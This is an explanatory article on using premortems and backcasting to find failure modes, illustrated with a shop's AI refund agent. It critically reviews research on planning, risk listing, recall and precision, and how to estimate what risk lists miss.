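An experimenter would also need to keep the rest of the procedure the same. Unlike in an ordinary meeting, people in a premortem usually write silently, take turns and discuss only failure, and any of these differences could lengthen the list. *The Premortem*, by Collins, summarises a 2010 experiment by Veinott and colleagues, who attributed the method's effect on confidence partly to treating failure as certain and partly to focusing on the reasons for it.

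Before the leader declares the failure, a development team can have each person spend a few minutes writing an anonymous list of what might go wrong. Comparing these lists with the reasons given later gives a rough idea of where the extra reasons come from. Those that appear only after the declaration are more likely to be new ideas, although some will come from the extra time to think. Asking people afterwards which worries were new to them is unreliable, because hindsight bias may lead them to say they had known all along.

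## How does backcasting from a desired future reveal failure modes?

Backcasting alone produces a plan, which is a set of conditions and the order in which a team has to bring them about. To find failure modes, the team then has to suppose that each condition is false and ask how that could happen.

### From the future back to the present

Robinson designed backcasting to help people choose policies. By 1990, as the transport researchers Geurs and van Wee quote him, he wanted it to determine whether the desired future was physically possible and which policies would achieve it. In *Futures under glass*, Robinson (1990) proposed the method for changes over 20 to 100 years, with national problems of environment and development in mind. In 1996, the Swedish researcher Karl Dreborg described how backcasting differs from forecasting at every level from philosophy to technique. He considered backcasting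 suitable for complex problems that call for major change, where present trends lead the wrong way.

A refund agent is a much smaller problem than a national energy system, but the same reasoning works for it. A development team can reduce it to four steps:

1. Describe the desired future precisely enough that people could agree whether it has arrived.
2. List what must be true for that future to hold.
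3. Put those conditions in order, from the future back to today.
4. Look for obstacles, meaning conditions that don't hold now and that nothing in the plan will bring about.

For the shop, the desired future might be that a year after launch, refunds are correct and disputes are rare. The team needs to define both terms. A "correct" refund could be the amount an experienced employee would have paid under the shop's rules, and a "dispute" could be any case in which a customer challenges a decision with the shop or a bank. Rare disputes would be a poor goal without correct refunds, because disputes also become rare when the shop hides its complaints form.

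New Zealand's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet advises people to explore a range of possible futures in a separate exercise before backcasting. Otherwise, the future they desire may turn out to be much the same as the present. The shop's team could consider a year when the number of messages triples, or one when fraudsters share advice on how to get money out of the agent. Keeping refunds correct in those years too will require a longer list of conditions.

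Suppose the team arrives at three conditions:

- The written rules settle every kind of request that the agent handles.
- The agent has a complete and current record of the order when it decides.
- A customer who thinks a decision is wrong can reach an employee with the power to change it.

The team can check whether a condition belongs on the list by asking if the desired future could happen without it. "The agent runs on the newest model" fails this check because an older model might issue correct refunds for years.

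The third step starts at month twelve and works backward. For the shop to know by then that its refunds were correct, someone must have checked a sample of them every week for months. That person needs rules to check against, so the rules must exist before launch. Suppose the shop's lawyers must approve the rules, which takes eight weeks, and the launch is five weeks away. The team will see this conflict only when it puts the rules, the weekly checks and the launch date in order, because each looks fine separately.

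### Negating each condition

An obstacle of this kind means the team's plan won't work as it stands. Panda mentions anticipating obstacles as one benefit of backcasting, but to find failure modes, the team also has to work out what the agent would do wrong if the shop launched anyway.

The extra step relies on a simple piece of logic. If a future *S* requires a condition *C*, then *S* cannot hold where *C* is false:

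> If *S* → *C*, then not-*C* → not-*S*.

The goal fails if any necessary condition is not met, so each condition gives the team one way to fail. This holds only if the condition is in fact necessary. For instance, the shop could send disputes to an independent arbitrator instead of an employee, and could then still reach its goal without meeting the third condition.

A simple negation such as "the record is not current" is too general to test. The team has to ask how the record could be out of date and what the agent would do as a result.

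| Condition | Negation | How it could come about | Failure mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rules settle every kind of request | Some requests have no written answer | The shop starts selling subscriptions in month four, and nobody updates the rules | The agent treats a cancelled subscription as returned goods and refunds the full price |
| The agent has a complete and current record | The record lacks something that has already happened | Telephone staff also issue refunds, and theirs reach the record overnight | The agent refunds an order that an employee refunded that morning |
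| A customer can reach an employee who can change the decision | Nobody with that power sees the complaint | To save staff time, the shop sends every message to the agent first | The agent rules on complaints about its own decisions |

The second row is another double refund, with a new cause. A running total in the agent's refund software would not prevent this one if the telephone staff use a different program. Each negation can have several causes, so it makes sense to collect three or four before moving on. For example, the order record might also be out of date because the parcel company reports deliveries late.

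The team can then reverse the check by asking whether the desired future could still fail to arrive if all three conditions held. It could, because an agent with clear rules and a perfect record might still misread a message, taking "the box arrived but it was empty" to mean that the goods had arrived. None of the three conditions covers how well the model applies the rules, so the team has a fourth condition to negate. The list may still be incomplete, since conditions that are each necessary may not be enough together.

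### From a condition to a test

The closest published parallel to this step comes from computer security. Vu (2026), in *Future-Back Threat Modeling*, begins with a plausible future loss, as a premortem would, and asks which present beliefs make the company feel safe from it. He calls these beliefs safety assumptions. Ordinary threat modelling, a systematic search for the ways an attacker could misuse a system, generally begins with the current system and known attacks. A safety assumption is a necessary condition for avoiding the loss, so Vu reaches the same kind of list from the opposite end. His method has six steps:

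1. The team gathers threat reports and forecasts as background.
2. It chooses a future loss, lists the assumptions that must hold if the company is to stay safe, and rates each as fragile or robust.
3. It rewrites each assumption as a hypothesis about a particular system under a particular future condition, and records what evidence would contradict it.
4. It collects that evidence, for example with simulated attacks, reviews of how systems are configured, or decoy systems that record what attackers do.
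5. Managers review the results and decide whether to reduce the risk, accept it, pass it on, avoid it, pay for better monitoring or investigate further.
6. The company acts on the decision and uses later incidents to revise its assumptions.

Vu illustrates the second step with an invented financial company that relies on AI to detect fraud. One of its fragile assumptions is that the models and their data remain protected against tampering. Unexplained drift in fraud scores would be an early sign that this is no longer true. Another assumption is that security will remain stable as automation takes over work from human analysts. Early signs that this assumption is failing include a growing backlog of alerts.

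The third and fourth steps are the most useful to a team that already has a list of negated conditions, because the team must say in advance what would prove an assumption wrong. Vu also distinguishes a test that fails from one whose result nobody could have seen. For example, if no complaint gets past the refund agent, a month without recorded disputes is no evidence that refunds are correct. The shop would first have to check that a dispute could be recorded.

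The method has very little validation. In his one worked case, Vu put a decoy server on the internet that imitated the management interface of FortiWeb, a firewall for web applications. The assumption was that such an interface is sufficiently protected against attack. The decoy received requests that matched a publicly reported method of attack. Vu could not rule out that they came from automated scans of the whole internet, and because the decoy was not a working interface, he could not tell whether the attack would have succeeded against a real one. He writes that the case illustrates the sequence of steps but does not validate the framework.

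The dates further limit what the case can show. According to Vu's references, the security company Rapid7 published its warning about the flaw on 13 November 2025, and his log of the requests is from 19 November, so he was testing a danger that the industry already knew about. It remains unclear whether starting from a future loss helps a team find a failure mode that nobody has reported.

### What each starting point tends to miss

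Backcasting should be good at finding things that are missing. If nobody has written a rule, taken on a job or built a way to appeal, there may be no incident to imagine. For example, when the agent rules on complaints about itself, the company may think it is succeeding because fewer complaints reach the staff. In a premortem, somebody would have to think of a customer who gave up, while backcasting leads the team to the problem by asking what "correct" requires. Backcasting should also be good at finding slow decay, such as rules that were complete at launch and have gaps by month four, and steps that have to happen in a certain order.

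A premortem should be better than backcasting at finding failures unrelated to the stated goal. In the earlier premortem on the refund agent, one customer kept using a swollen battery and another's new address was sent to her former husband. Both could happen even if every refund was correct. The agent could also meet its goal but cost more to run than it saves, and the shop would then switch it off. Awkward points are also harder to raise in backcasting, because someone describing a successful launch has no obvious opening for saying that the head of support opposes the project.

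These expectations follow from how the two questions work. The closest evidence comes from an experiment that compared imagined success with imagined failure, and from research on backward planning, in which people plan their own tasks from the last step to the first.

### Experiments on planning in reverse

Project managers have long recommended backward planning, sometimes called "back-casting", and claimed that it helps people see how steps depend on each other and what might get in the way. In *Backward planning*, Wiese, Buehler and Griffin (2016) ran what they believed were the first experiments to test the technique.

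In each of their four experiments, they randomly assigned people to plan backwards, forwards or without any instruction about direction. The participants then predicted when they would finish. In the first experiment, students imagined that it was 2 p.m. and that they had a dinner date at 8 p.m. They filled in a timeline of half-hour boxes, which ran from 8 p.m. back to 2 p.m. for the backward planners. The table gives the average time people expected to have left before the deadline.

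| Task | Participants | Backward | Forward | No instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Getting ready for an imagined date | 232 students | 31 minutes | 43 minutes | 45 minutes |
| Writing an imagined 12-page paper in two weeks | 136 students | 2.3 days | 3.4 days | 3.8 days |
| A real project of their own, due within a month | 147 students | 2.8 days | 3.9 days | 4.0 days |
| A real project of their own, due within two weeks | 187 paid online participants | 2.6 days | 4.1 days | 3.3 days |

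Backward planners expected to finish closer to the deadline in every experiment. People usually underestimate how long they will take, so a later prediction is likely to be more realistic. In the last experiment, Wiese and colleagues checked this with 125 people who had finished their projects two weeks later. On average, backward planners finished 0.2 days later than they had predicted, compared with 1.9 days for forward planners and 1.2 days for people given no instructions.

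Better foresight explains only part of that difference. Among those who finished, the backward planners had predicted 2.8 days to spare and the people without instructions 3.0. The two groups differed mainly in when they finished, with 2.6 days left for the backward planners and 1.8 for the others. The effect on finishing times was not statistically significant, so this difference could be due to chance. The comparison also leaves out 36 people who answered the follow-up but had not reported finishing, and they are the most likely to have been too optimistic.

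The results on obstacles matter more to a team looking for failure modes, but they are weaker. Backward planners expected more trouble in the two experiments with imagined tasks. In the first, they rated potential obstacles at 4.3 on a seven-point scale, compared with about 3.8 in the other groups. In the second, the researchers mistakenly left out most of their questions about obstacles, so they had only a rating of how hard the plan would be to follow. In the two experiments with real projects, the groups didn't differ significantly.

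Wiese and colleagues also tested whether backward planners predicted later completion times because they expected obstacles, and found no sign of this in the first three experiments. Planning backwards may instead work by changing how people think about time. In those experiments, when asked about a date or meeting that had been "moved forward", backward planners were more likely to take this to mean earlier, as if the event were coming towards them. A deadline that seems to be approaching might make people more cautious without bringing any new problems to mind.

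Park, Lu and Hedgcock (2017), in *Relative Effects of Forward and Backward Planning on Goal Pursuit*, found that people who planned backward from a goal were more motivated, more confident of reaching it and less worried about time. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Trying to Get Ahead?*, they ran five studies in which students planned for schoolwork, exams or job interviews. Backward planners saw the necessary steps more clearly and kept to their plans better when the goal was complex, but the direction made no difference for simple goals. One of the researchers reports in Quartz's *The order in which you plan makes a difference* that students who planned backward for a final exam also scored higher on it.

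Ünlü's (2024) master's thesis, *Goal Distance as Boundary Condition for Backward Planning*, repeated part of this work with people planning an event one month or six months away. Backward planning again raised confidence and lowered the sense of time pressure, especially for the event six months away. But it did not make the plans clearer, and people found forward planning easier.

The two lines of research fit together poorly. Participants in the 2016 experiments expected to finish later, and in the first two experiments they also expected more trouble, while participants in the 2017 studies became more confident. The same person could, though, expect to finish later and also feel surer of finishing. One explanation the Association for Psychological Science offers for the 2017 results is that people who start from the goal assume the effort succeeded, while people who start from the present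 have to think through what might go wrong. If that is right, plain backcasting could make a team surer of its plan and less alert to the ways it could fail.

In these experiments, the researchers asked people how likely problems were in general. They didn't ask for a list of specific problems, which a risk method needs to produce, or compare such a list with what later went wrong, so the studies give no estimate of recall or precision. The participants also worked alone, mostly on familiar kinds of tasks such as essays and exams, whereas the members of a team building an AI agent have to persuade each other and may never have built one before.

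The result on time carries over best. A team that works back from its launch date will probably set a less optimistic schedule, and it may notice steps it would otherwise have forgotten. For failure modes, the experiments provide a reason to make the negation a separate step with its own time for silent writing, since the rest of the exercise has people thinking about success. Rollier and Turner's result on conditions to monitor also supports this, because looking back from success brought no gain there.

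Writing down the negations may still not change the plan. Wiese and colleagues review studies in which researchers told people to consider possible problems before predicting when they would finish. In some studies people allowed more time, and in others their predictions stayed the same. One explanation for the unchanged predictions is that people who want to finish early find reasons to dismiss obstacles. A negated condition therefore needs a test and an owner, just as a premortem card does.

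### Objectives that nobody wrote down

Backcasting can only find threats to the future that the team described. If the description omits an objective, the team won't derive conditions for it or negate them to find failure modes. The shop's desired future includes correct refunds and rare disputes but not privacy, so even a careful team would never derive the condition that the agent reveals an address only to the account's owner.

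People easily leave out objectives they care about. Samuel Bond, Kurt Carlson and Ralph Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, asked people to list their objectives for a decision that mattered to them, and later to pick out the relevant ones from a longer list. Across three studies, participants had left out nearly half of the objectives they later recognised as their own, and they rated the missing ones almost as important as those they had thought of. If a development team does no better, nearly half of its objectives for the system could be missing when it starts negating them. The participants were thinking about their own decisions, though, and a group might do better by pooling its lists.

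A team can reduce the problem by having each member write a separate description of the desired future before anyone speaks. It can also use a premortem to find what the description lacks. For each reason in the premortem, the team asks which objective the imagined harm would violate. The accident with the swollen battery would violate "nobody gets hurt by following the agent's advice". If the desired future doesn't include that objective, the team adds it and works back again. To meet it, the agent must recognise a dangerous product from a customer's own words and pass the message on, and an employee must be available to read it. If the support desk closes at six, nobody is there to read it at night. The premortem described only one battery accident, but working back from the missing objective reveals a fault that would affect any dangerous product reported in the evening.

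Including outsiders should also add objectives, though it can create a different problem. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (Smith, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop on how open AI models and their data should be. Seventy-five people registered, a little over half from universities and the rest mainly from civil society, industry and government. In groups of seven to nine, they imagined the world they wanted to live in ten years later, then worked backward to the forms of openness, governance and design that could make it possible. In further sessions they proposed actions and then research questions.

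The workshop's participants valued shared prosperity, democratic control of AI, personal control over data and a sustainable environment. Their proposals for governance included public computing facilities, rules for government purchasing and payment for people who contribute to open projects. The organisers did not ask for failure modes, and the workshop covered a whole field of technology, so it provides little evidence of how backcasting would perform on one system.

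Backcasting did bring out conflicts between the conditions for the desired future. Participants broadly agreed on the future they wanted but disagreed once they had to say what it required. One group wrote that openness "is not voluntary; it is compulsory" but also that systems should be closed where this protects marginalised communities. One proposal would shield open developers from legal penalties, while another would hold developers liable for foreseeable harm. Smith and colleagues found most of these tensions afterwards, by comparing proposals that could not easily coexist. Few came up as open arguments during the workshop. The researcher who led the analysis had also helped to run the workshop, so someone else might have identified different tensions.

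A development team can make the same comparison with its own list by taking the conditions two at a time and asking whether both can be true. For example, the shop's accountants need the messages behind each refund for their year-end review, but its privacy policy promises to delete customers' messages after 30 days. Each condition looks sensible by itself, and negating either one would lead the team to protect it more firmly. Together, they mean the shop will either break its promise to customers or be unable to explain most of the year's refunds.

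## Do premortems find the important risks in technical teams?

Premortems produce long lists of risks, and in several experiments they made people less confident in a plan. There is much less evidence that they find the important risks, because few researchers have compared the lists with what later went wrong.

Discussions of the method often run together five different outcomes:

- the number of reasons a team writes down;
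- recall, the share of the real failure modes that appear on the list;
- precision, the share of the listed failure modes that are real;
- the change in people's confidence in the plan;
- the change in the plan itself.

Suppose the refund agent has 20 failure modes that would show up within a year. The shop's team lists 15, and 8 of those are real. Its recall is 8 out of 20, or 40%, and its precision is 8 out of 15, or 53%. If the team adds ten false alarms, recall stays at 40% but precision falls to 8 out of 25, or 32%. Recall counts a misspelt greeting and a leaked address equally, so a team that cares mainly about the worst failures has to count those separately. The list might also make the manager much less sure of the launch without changing the plan.

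The 1989 study counted reasons, but other sources have presented its 30% figure as a gain in finding real risks. EFCOG cites it as an increase of up to 30% in the ability to identify risks, and *A Human-Centered Approach to Interactive Machine Learning* (2019), a guide for designers of machine-learning systems, claims a 30% gain in correctly identifying reasons.

### Longer lists

Assuming that a plan has failed does not always produce a longer list than other structured exercises. In 2017, a researcher at Michigan Technological University reported two experiments comparing the premortem with a worst-case-scenario method. In one, 72 members of university organisations evaluated their own group's plan for an engineering task, and the two methods produced similar numbers of reasons and solutions. In the other, 82 people worked alone or in groups on a complex plan that was new to them. Those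 who did a premortem gave more reasons, and groups proposed more solutions than individuals.

People who know a plan well may already have worries in mind, whatever the prompt. If so, the premise would help most with unfamiliar plans. The experiments also differed in other ways, and 72 people may be too few to detect a modest difference. But development teams usually evaluate their own plans, so the experiment that found no gain is closer to their situation.

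In both experiments, the two methods led people to different kinds of reasons, and in the first they also led to different kinds of solutions. A team can therefore gain from using both methods, even if each produces the same number of reasons. For example, if each method produces ten reasons and five appear on both lists, the team ends up with fifteen different reasons.

Trotman, Simnett and Khalifa (2009), in *Impact of the type of audit team discussions*, studied auditors, who have to think of ways a company's accounts might hide fraud. Some groups only discussed the question, some received brainstorming guidelines and others received premortem instructions. The brainstorming and premortem groups both listed more potential frauds than the groups that only discussed the question, and the result held for several measures of quantity and quality.

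*Team Performance and Reducing Risk* (Dickinson, 2018), a business-school project reviewing premortem research, says the premortem outperformed brainstorming in the study of 111 auditors by Trotman and colleagues. The study's abstract claims only that each method beat plain discussion, so a team that already brainstorms under good rules may gain little by switching to premortems.

Counting is also difficult when one risk leads to another. In *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks to Support Ideation* (2026), teams listed the risks of AI systems, some with help from a network of AI agents. They weren't doing premortems, but their subject is closer to the refund agent than audits or flu plans are. Teams with the agents' help listed 21.1 risks on average, and the others listed 15.6. Both groups averaged 5.2 immediate consequences, so the whole difference came from later ones. The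 assisted teams averaged 8.7 consequences at the second level and 7.2 at the third.

The unassisted teams averaged 5.2 entries at every level, which is consistent with writing one consequence for each risk and one further consequence for each of those. The assisted teams may have listed more consequences of the same risks, in which case many of their extra entries could be effects of failure modes already on the list. Knowing those effects helps a team judge how serious a failure would be, but doesn't improve recall.

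### Confidence can move in either direction

*Evaluating the effectiveness of the PreMortem technique on plan confidence* (Veinott, Klein and Wiggins, 2010) measured how sure people felt about a plan. According to Collins's chapter *The Premortem*, 178 university students assessed a lockdown plan for an H1N1 flu outbreak. Some did a premortem, while others listed pros and cons, listed only cons or wrote a critique, and a control group did none of these. Confidence fell about twice as far after the premortem as after either kind of list. The participants then wrote solutions, and confidence recovered most in the premortem group.

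Dickinson describes the initial fall in confidence as a reduction in overconfidence, but this can't be established without knowing how likely the plan was to work. If the plan was sound, losing confidence in it would be a mistake. The recovery is just as hard to interpret, because a team that has written a solution beside each problem may feel reassured before anyone has checked that the solutions work.

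*Premortem*, a research poster by Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, compared imagined failure with imagined success. In the study, 53 students read an email in which the university's computer department reported a possible security breach and gave everyone five days to change their password or lose access to the network. The students rated from 0 to 100 how confident they were that this plan would succeed. One group then imagined that the plan had completely failed and gave reasons, another did the same for complete success, and a control group did an unrelated task. Everyone then rated their confidence again.

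Confidence fell more in the group that imagined failure than in the other two. The difference was statistically significant (*p* = .024) and large by the usual convention (0.81 standard deviations). The group that imagined success did not differ significantly from the control group. This fits the worry that a team doing plain backcasting may remain content with a weak plan. However, the students only explained a success, while a backcasting team also works back from it to the conditions it required.

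According to the poster's discussion, the procedure "led to better idea generation", but the reported results are ratings of confidence and of how well people understood the plan. Those ratings don't measure whether the students who imagined failure had better ideas.

Keysor and colleagues also had 43 students do a premortem either alone or in a group. They expected groups to lose more confidence but found no significant difference. The poster's statistics contain an error, since an *F* value of 0.85 would give a *p* value of about .36 rather than the printed .772, but neither would be significant. The experiment is too small to show that the two arrangements are equally good. The main reason for meeting as a group is to learn about risks from each other, and a measure of confidence doesn't capture that. An engineer and a support manager may be equally worried about the refund agent while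 knowing about different failure modes.

Listing more risks can make people more optimistic. Jørgensen, in *Identification of More Risks Can Lead to Increased Over-Optimism*, ran four experiments with software developers in Ukraine, Vietnam and Poland and project managers in Norway. He randomly assigned them to spend less or more effort identifying risks. The developers then estimated how much work a piece of software would take, and the project managers estimated the chance that a project to organise a conference would succeed. All four experiments supported his hypothesis that people who spend more effort identifying risks become more optimistic or more confident.

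Jørgensen chose simple software with no hidden complexities, so the extra effort was unlikely to uncover anything serious. One of his explanations is that people begin with the worst risks and finish with minor ones, so the minor ones are freshest in their minds when they make the estimate. Similarly, Trotman and colleagues found that auditors who listed more potential frauds judged fraud less likely.

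These experiments don't contradict the ones on premortems. Jørgensen didn't tell his participants that the project had failed, and he compared longer lists with shorter ones, whereas the premortem experiments compared methods. But given both sets of results, a change in confidence is a poor substitute for counting the risks a team has found. The results also suggest that if the shop's team needs a new launch date after its premortem, it should reread the worst items before estimating, since the last few cards may have been about trivial problems.

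### The torpedo experiment

The best evidence on important risks comes from an experiment by Gallop, Willy and Bischoff, published in 2016, which is also the subject of Gallop's dissertation. *How to Catch a Black Swan* examined whether premortems help people identify "black swans", risks that are unprecedented, hard to predict and potentially catastrophic. The participants were 101 experienced programme managers and engineers from government and the defence industry, who resemble a technical team much more closely than students do.

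In the experiment described in *The Premortem*, researchers randomly assigned participants to teams of four to six and trained each team in either brainstorming or the premortem. Every team received the same plan to add a proximity fuse, which goes off when the target is near, to a torpedo with a contact fuse, which goes off on impact. The teams had 45 minutes to identify risks and recommend changes.

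A panel of senior faculty members, who didn't know which technique each team had used, then scored each risk for creativity and plausibility, and each recommended change for creativity and usefulness. An item counted as "quality" if it scored above 70 on both scales. The torpedo plan was based on a historical project, so the panel could also check whether a team had named the dangers that the people on that project had missed.

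Teams that used the premortem identified more quality risks, proposed better changes to the plan and named more of the historical surprises. The last result is a limited measure of recall. The panel compared the teams' lists with events that had really happened, but only with the surprises in one project, not the ordinary failures that can also ruin a project. Some defence engineers may have known the history, but random assignment should have spread them between the two techniques.

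The score for quality risks is based on plausibility and creativity, so it doesn't measure precision. A plausible risk may never happen, and a serious risk can miss the threshold because it is too familiar to seem creative. On the refund agent's list, "staff approve large refunds without reading the case" might well score below 70 for creativity but could cost the shop more than any of the more creative risks.

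Gallop reports that the premortem was superior "in three of the hypothesis tests", which implies that it wasn't superior in others. The three are probably the tests on quality risks, changes to the plan and black swans, the three advantages that Dickinson lists. All of them concern what the teams produced.

The researchers also recorded how often team members offered unique ideas, built on someone else's idea, gave a different perspective or criticised an idea, and asked participants how well their team had collaborated and how effective the technique was. The null results were probably among these measures. If so, they weaken the researchers' explanation that a premortem brings out different views within a team and stops people from deliberately ignoring what they would rather not know.

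The experiment's sample was also smaller than its 101 participants suggest, because each team submitted one set of risks. The 51 people who did premortems worked in teams of four to six, which makes between 9 and 12 teams. The 50 who brainstormed made up about as many, so two or three unusually good teams could have affected the result. The premortem's advantage also doesn't show what share of the historical surprises its teams found. A team could name twice as many as its rivals and still miss most of them.

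### What teams do with the list

*Premortem light* (2016) tested a short premortem with 48 officer-training cadets at Michigan Technological University, who worked in small teams on six unfamiliar field challenges. Each team used the premortem for half of the challenges and its usual way of checking a plan for the other half. With the premortem, the teams made better plans, got stuck on one approach less often and made fewer errors, without taking longer overall. A later account of the research, which gives the number of cadets as 52, also reports fewer fouls and less fixation.

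Every team tried both approaches, so the result can't be due to stronger teams having used the premortem. Errors are also closer to what a project leader cares about than the length of a list. But the cadets acted soon after planning, whereas a software company may need months to build what it planned. The experiment also doesn't show that the cadets discovered risks they would otherwise have missed. They might have done as well if someone had just made them stop and look for a different approach.

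Teams with more time may still not fix their main problem. The ten teams in *Premortems in Game Development Teams* held their premortems early in a year-long project and thought of an average of 16.7 mitigations each, almost one for every reason for failure they listed. Many of these reasons concerned the game's complexity, such as too many levels or story branches. Most teams found solutions, but few revised their plans to make the game less complex.

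That may sometimes have been sensible, if a team had another way to cope with the complexity. More likely, teams find it easier to add a weekly meeting than to remove levels they have been looking forward to building. Similarly, the shop could add reports and alerts for the refund agent but keep every permission that made them necessary. A team can guard against this by marking each response as something it will add or something it will give up. If the team isn't giving anything up, the leader should ask why.

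Dickinson suggests holding another session halfway through the project, which he calls a "midmortem". He bases the idea on a 1988 field study by Connie Gersick, who followed eight project groups. The groups kept to the habits of their first meeting until about the midpoint, then changed how they worked, and afterwards became hard to influence again. A game team that refused to cut levels in the first month might therefore agree to cut them in the sixth. Dickinson taught the idea to a class of business students and collected opinions from 14 of them, most from his own year of the programme. They liked it, but he didn't measure whether a midmortem changes plans.

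The studies measured these outcomes:

| Study | People | Outcomes measured |
|---|---|---|
| Trotman and colleagues | 111 auditors | Number and quality of potential frauds |
| Veinott and colleagues | 178 students | Confidence |
| Gallop | 101 managers and engineers | Rated quality of risks, recall of one project's surprises, proposed changes to the plan |
| *Premortem light* | 48 cadets | Quality of plans, fixation, errors, time |
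| Michigan worst-case experiments | 72 and 82 people | Number and kinds of reasons and solutions |
| Keysor and colleagues | 53 and 43 students | Confidence and understanding |
| *Premortems in Game Development Teams* | 68 people in ten teams | Number of reasons and mitigations, changes to the plan |

### Why 74% at Savannah River is not recall

The largest field record comes from the Savannah River nuclear site, where 39 premortems identified 1,232 risks, with between 11 and 60 in each. EFCOG calculates that the teams identified and wrote down a risk every three and a half minutes. It says other methods produce only a fraction as many, but gives no figures for them.

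After a premortem, the site's project teams normally sort the risks by type of work, such as design, construction or testing. They then use checklists and brainstorming to look for more risks of each type. Of the 425 risks that reached the projects' registers, 313 (74%) came from premortems and the other 112 came from these later reviews. EFCOG concludes that premortems identify "the vast majority of risks".

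That conclusion treats 74% as recall. To calculate recall, EFCOG would have to divide by all the real risks the projects faced, but 425 is only the number that somebody listed. If every listed risk was real, recall would be 74% if the registers were complete, but 37% if they held only half of the real risks. A risk that both the premortem and the review missed is in neither the numerator nor the denominator, so missing it does not lower the result.

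The order of the sessions also favours the premortem, because risks that both methods would have found count only for the one that comes first. If a project has 100 real risks and each method would independently find 65 of them, the premortem finds 65 and the review then adds about 23, which is 65% of the remaining 35. The premortem therefore accounts for 74% of the 88 risks in the register, even though the two methods are equally good. The review would account for the same share if it came first.

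The two methods at Savannah River were not independent, because the reviewers started from the premortem's list. The reviewers also worked later, when the team knew more about the project. EFCOG mentions this later timing and the checklists as possible reasons why the reviewers found risks that the premortem had missed.

EFCOG also reports how serious the risks were. Of those from premortems, 6% were "force majeure" (major events outside anyone's control), 13% were high, 41% moderate and 40% low. It gives the same four percentages for the risks from the later reviews. This could be a coincidence, or someone may have copied the same chart twice. If the figures are right, about 21 of the 112 later risks were high or force majeure, which would be a good reason to follow EFCOG's advice never to make a premortem a project's only risk assessment.

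Fewer than half of the risks listed in a premortem may reach the project's risk register. EFCOG graded the risks of 19 projects whose registers were far enough along, and premortems for projects listed 34 risks on average. If the 313 risks came from those 19 projects and their lists were of average length, the teams had started with about 650. The risks left out weren't necessarily false alarms, since a team might have merged duplicates or dealt with a risk at once. The risks in the registers may not all have been real either, because a register contains what people still consider worth watching. To estimate what share of the listed risks were real, someone would have to record which ones later happened or were confirmed by a test.

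### Estimating what two groups missed

A team can roughly estimate how many failure modes it has missed by splitting into two groups. Both hear the same briefing, then hold separate premortems without seeing each other's lists. The smaller the share of failure modes that appear on both lists, the more the team has probably missed.

Suppose one group lists 18 failure modes and the other lists 15, with 9 in common. The smaller list contains half of the larger one. If the second group's chance of finding a failure mode does not depend on whether the first group found it, it should also have found about half of all the failure modes there are. Its 15 are then half of the total, which gives an estimate of 30:

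> 18 × 15 ÷ 9 = 30

The groups have found 18 + 15 − 9 = 24 different failure modes, so about six of the estimated 30 are still missing. On this estimate, the larger list has a recall of 60%, the smaller list 50%, and the two together 80%. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way, by marking and releasing one catch and then counting the marked fish in the next.

Failure modes are harder to count than fish because some are much easier to find than others. Suppose the refund agent has 20 obvious failure modes and 20 obscure ones. Each group finds 16 of the obvious ones and only 2 of the obscure ones, for a list of 18. By chance, about 13 will be on both lists. The estimated total is then 18 × 18 ÷ 13, or about 25. Together the groups have found 23, so they would conclude that they had missed about two, when they had missed 17 of the 40.

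Shared blind spots make the estimate too low. If neither group includes anyone who understands the parcel company's tracking system, failures that start there will probably appear on neither list, and the overlap can't reveal them. Two halves of the same development team will share many such gaps because they have read the same documents and had the same arguments about the launch.

Missed matches, by contrast, push the estimate up. One group may write "double refund" and the other "paid twice for a broken kettle", and the person comparing the lists may not see that these are the same failure mode. If they miss three of the nine matches, the estimated total rises from 30 to 45. They therefore have to apply the same grouping rule to both lists.

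False alarms that appear on only one list also raise the estimate. Suppose tests show that four of the larger list's unique items and three of the smaller list's are not real. The lists shrink to 14 and 12 items, still with 9 in common, and the estimate falls to about 19. So it is better to recalculate after testing than to rely on the first result.

The estimate also depends on how the groups are chosen. If all the developers are in one group and all the support staff in the other, their lists may have little in common simply because they know different things. With only three shared failure modes, the estimate would rise to 90. Mixing the professions in each group avoids this but gives the groups more shared blind spots. Even with well-chosen groups, small numbers make the estimate unstable. Two fewer matches in the original example would raise it from 30 to 39, and two more would lower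 it to 25.

With that much uncertainty, the shop should not report that it has found 80% of the refund agent's failure modes. The comparison is more useful as a warning. If the two lists have little in common, the team has probably missed a lot and should hold another session. If the lists mostly overlap, the team still has to find out whether it knows the system well or its members all think alike.

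Incident records can reveal a failure that several groups all missed. In one hospital study, groups examined the use of two antibiotics with failure mode and effects analysis, a method for going through a process and scoring each possible failure. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* reports that the groups did not include omitted doses, although staff reported these more often than any other failure in the hospital trust's incident database. Comparing the groups' lists with each other would not have revealed this omission, even if the lists had matched closely.

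The shop could make the same check by saving its premortem list and comparing it with complaints, corrections and incident reports three months after launch. This too would measure recall only partially, because it misses failures that nobody reports. Precision is harder to judge from what happens after launch, because a good premortem leads the team to prevent some of the failures it lists. If the engineers add a running total and no double refunds occur, the warning about them will look like a false alarm. To avoid that, they should test the agent for each listed failure before fixing it and record which ones they could produce.

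## What is known about teams that build AI systems?

There appears to be no published trial or detailed case study of a team using a premortem or backcasting on an AI system it was building. The nearest evidence comes from an experiment in which AI practitioners listed the harms their own projects could cause, a long series of ethics workshops at Google, and a small study of how professionals choose between ideas for AI products.

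*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies, published between 2019 and August 2025, of people in industry who try to build AI responsibly. Interviews were the main method in 106 of the studies, 26 used workshops, and only two ran controlled experiments. Researchers therefore know much more about what practitioners say about their work than about which methods improve it.

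### Recommendations and company documents

Several writers have recommended premortems to AI teams. *Making Responsible AI the Norm rather than the Exception* (2021) compares them to the wargames that American defence and intelligence agencies hold. *A Brief Guide to Designing and Evaluating Human-Centered Interactive Machine Learning* (2022) tells designers to write down failure modes, work back from each one to what might have led to a different result, and then look at how related designs turned out. The last step is sensible because it brings in some real history. Neither work tests the exercise, and the guide supports it with the 30% figure from 1989.

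No major AI company appears to have said publicly that its teams run premortems or use backcasting. The companies that build the most capable systems publish safety frameworks explaining how they intend to manage severe risks. According to *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), these frameworks mention expert workshops, internal discussions and forecasting but describe no systematic way of identifying hazards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many developers also say they use threat modelling to anticipate misuse. Some of the expert workshops may well include something like a premortem, but the descriptions are too general to tell.

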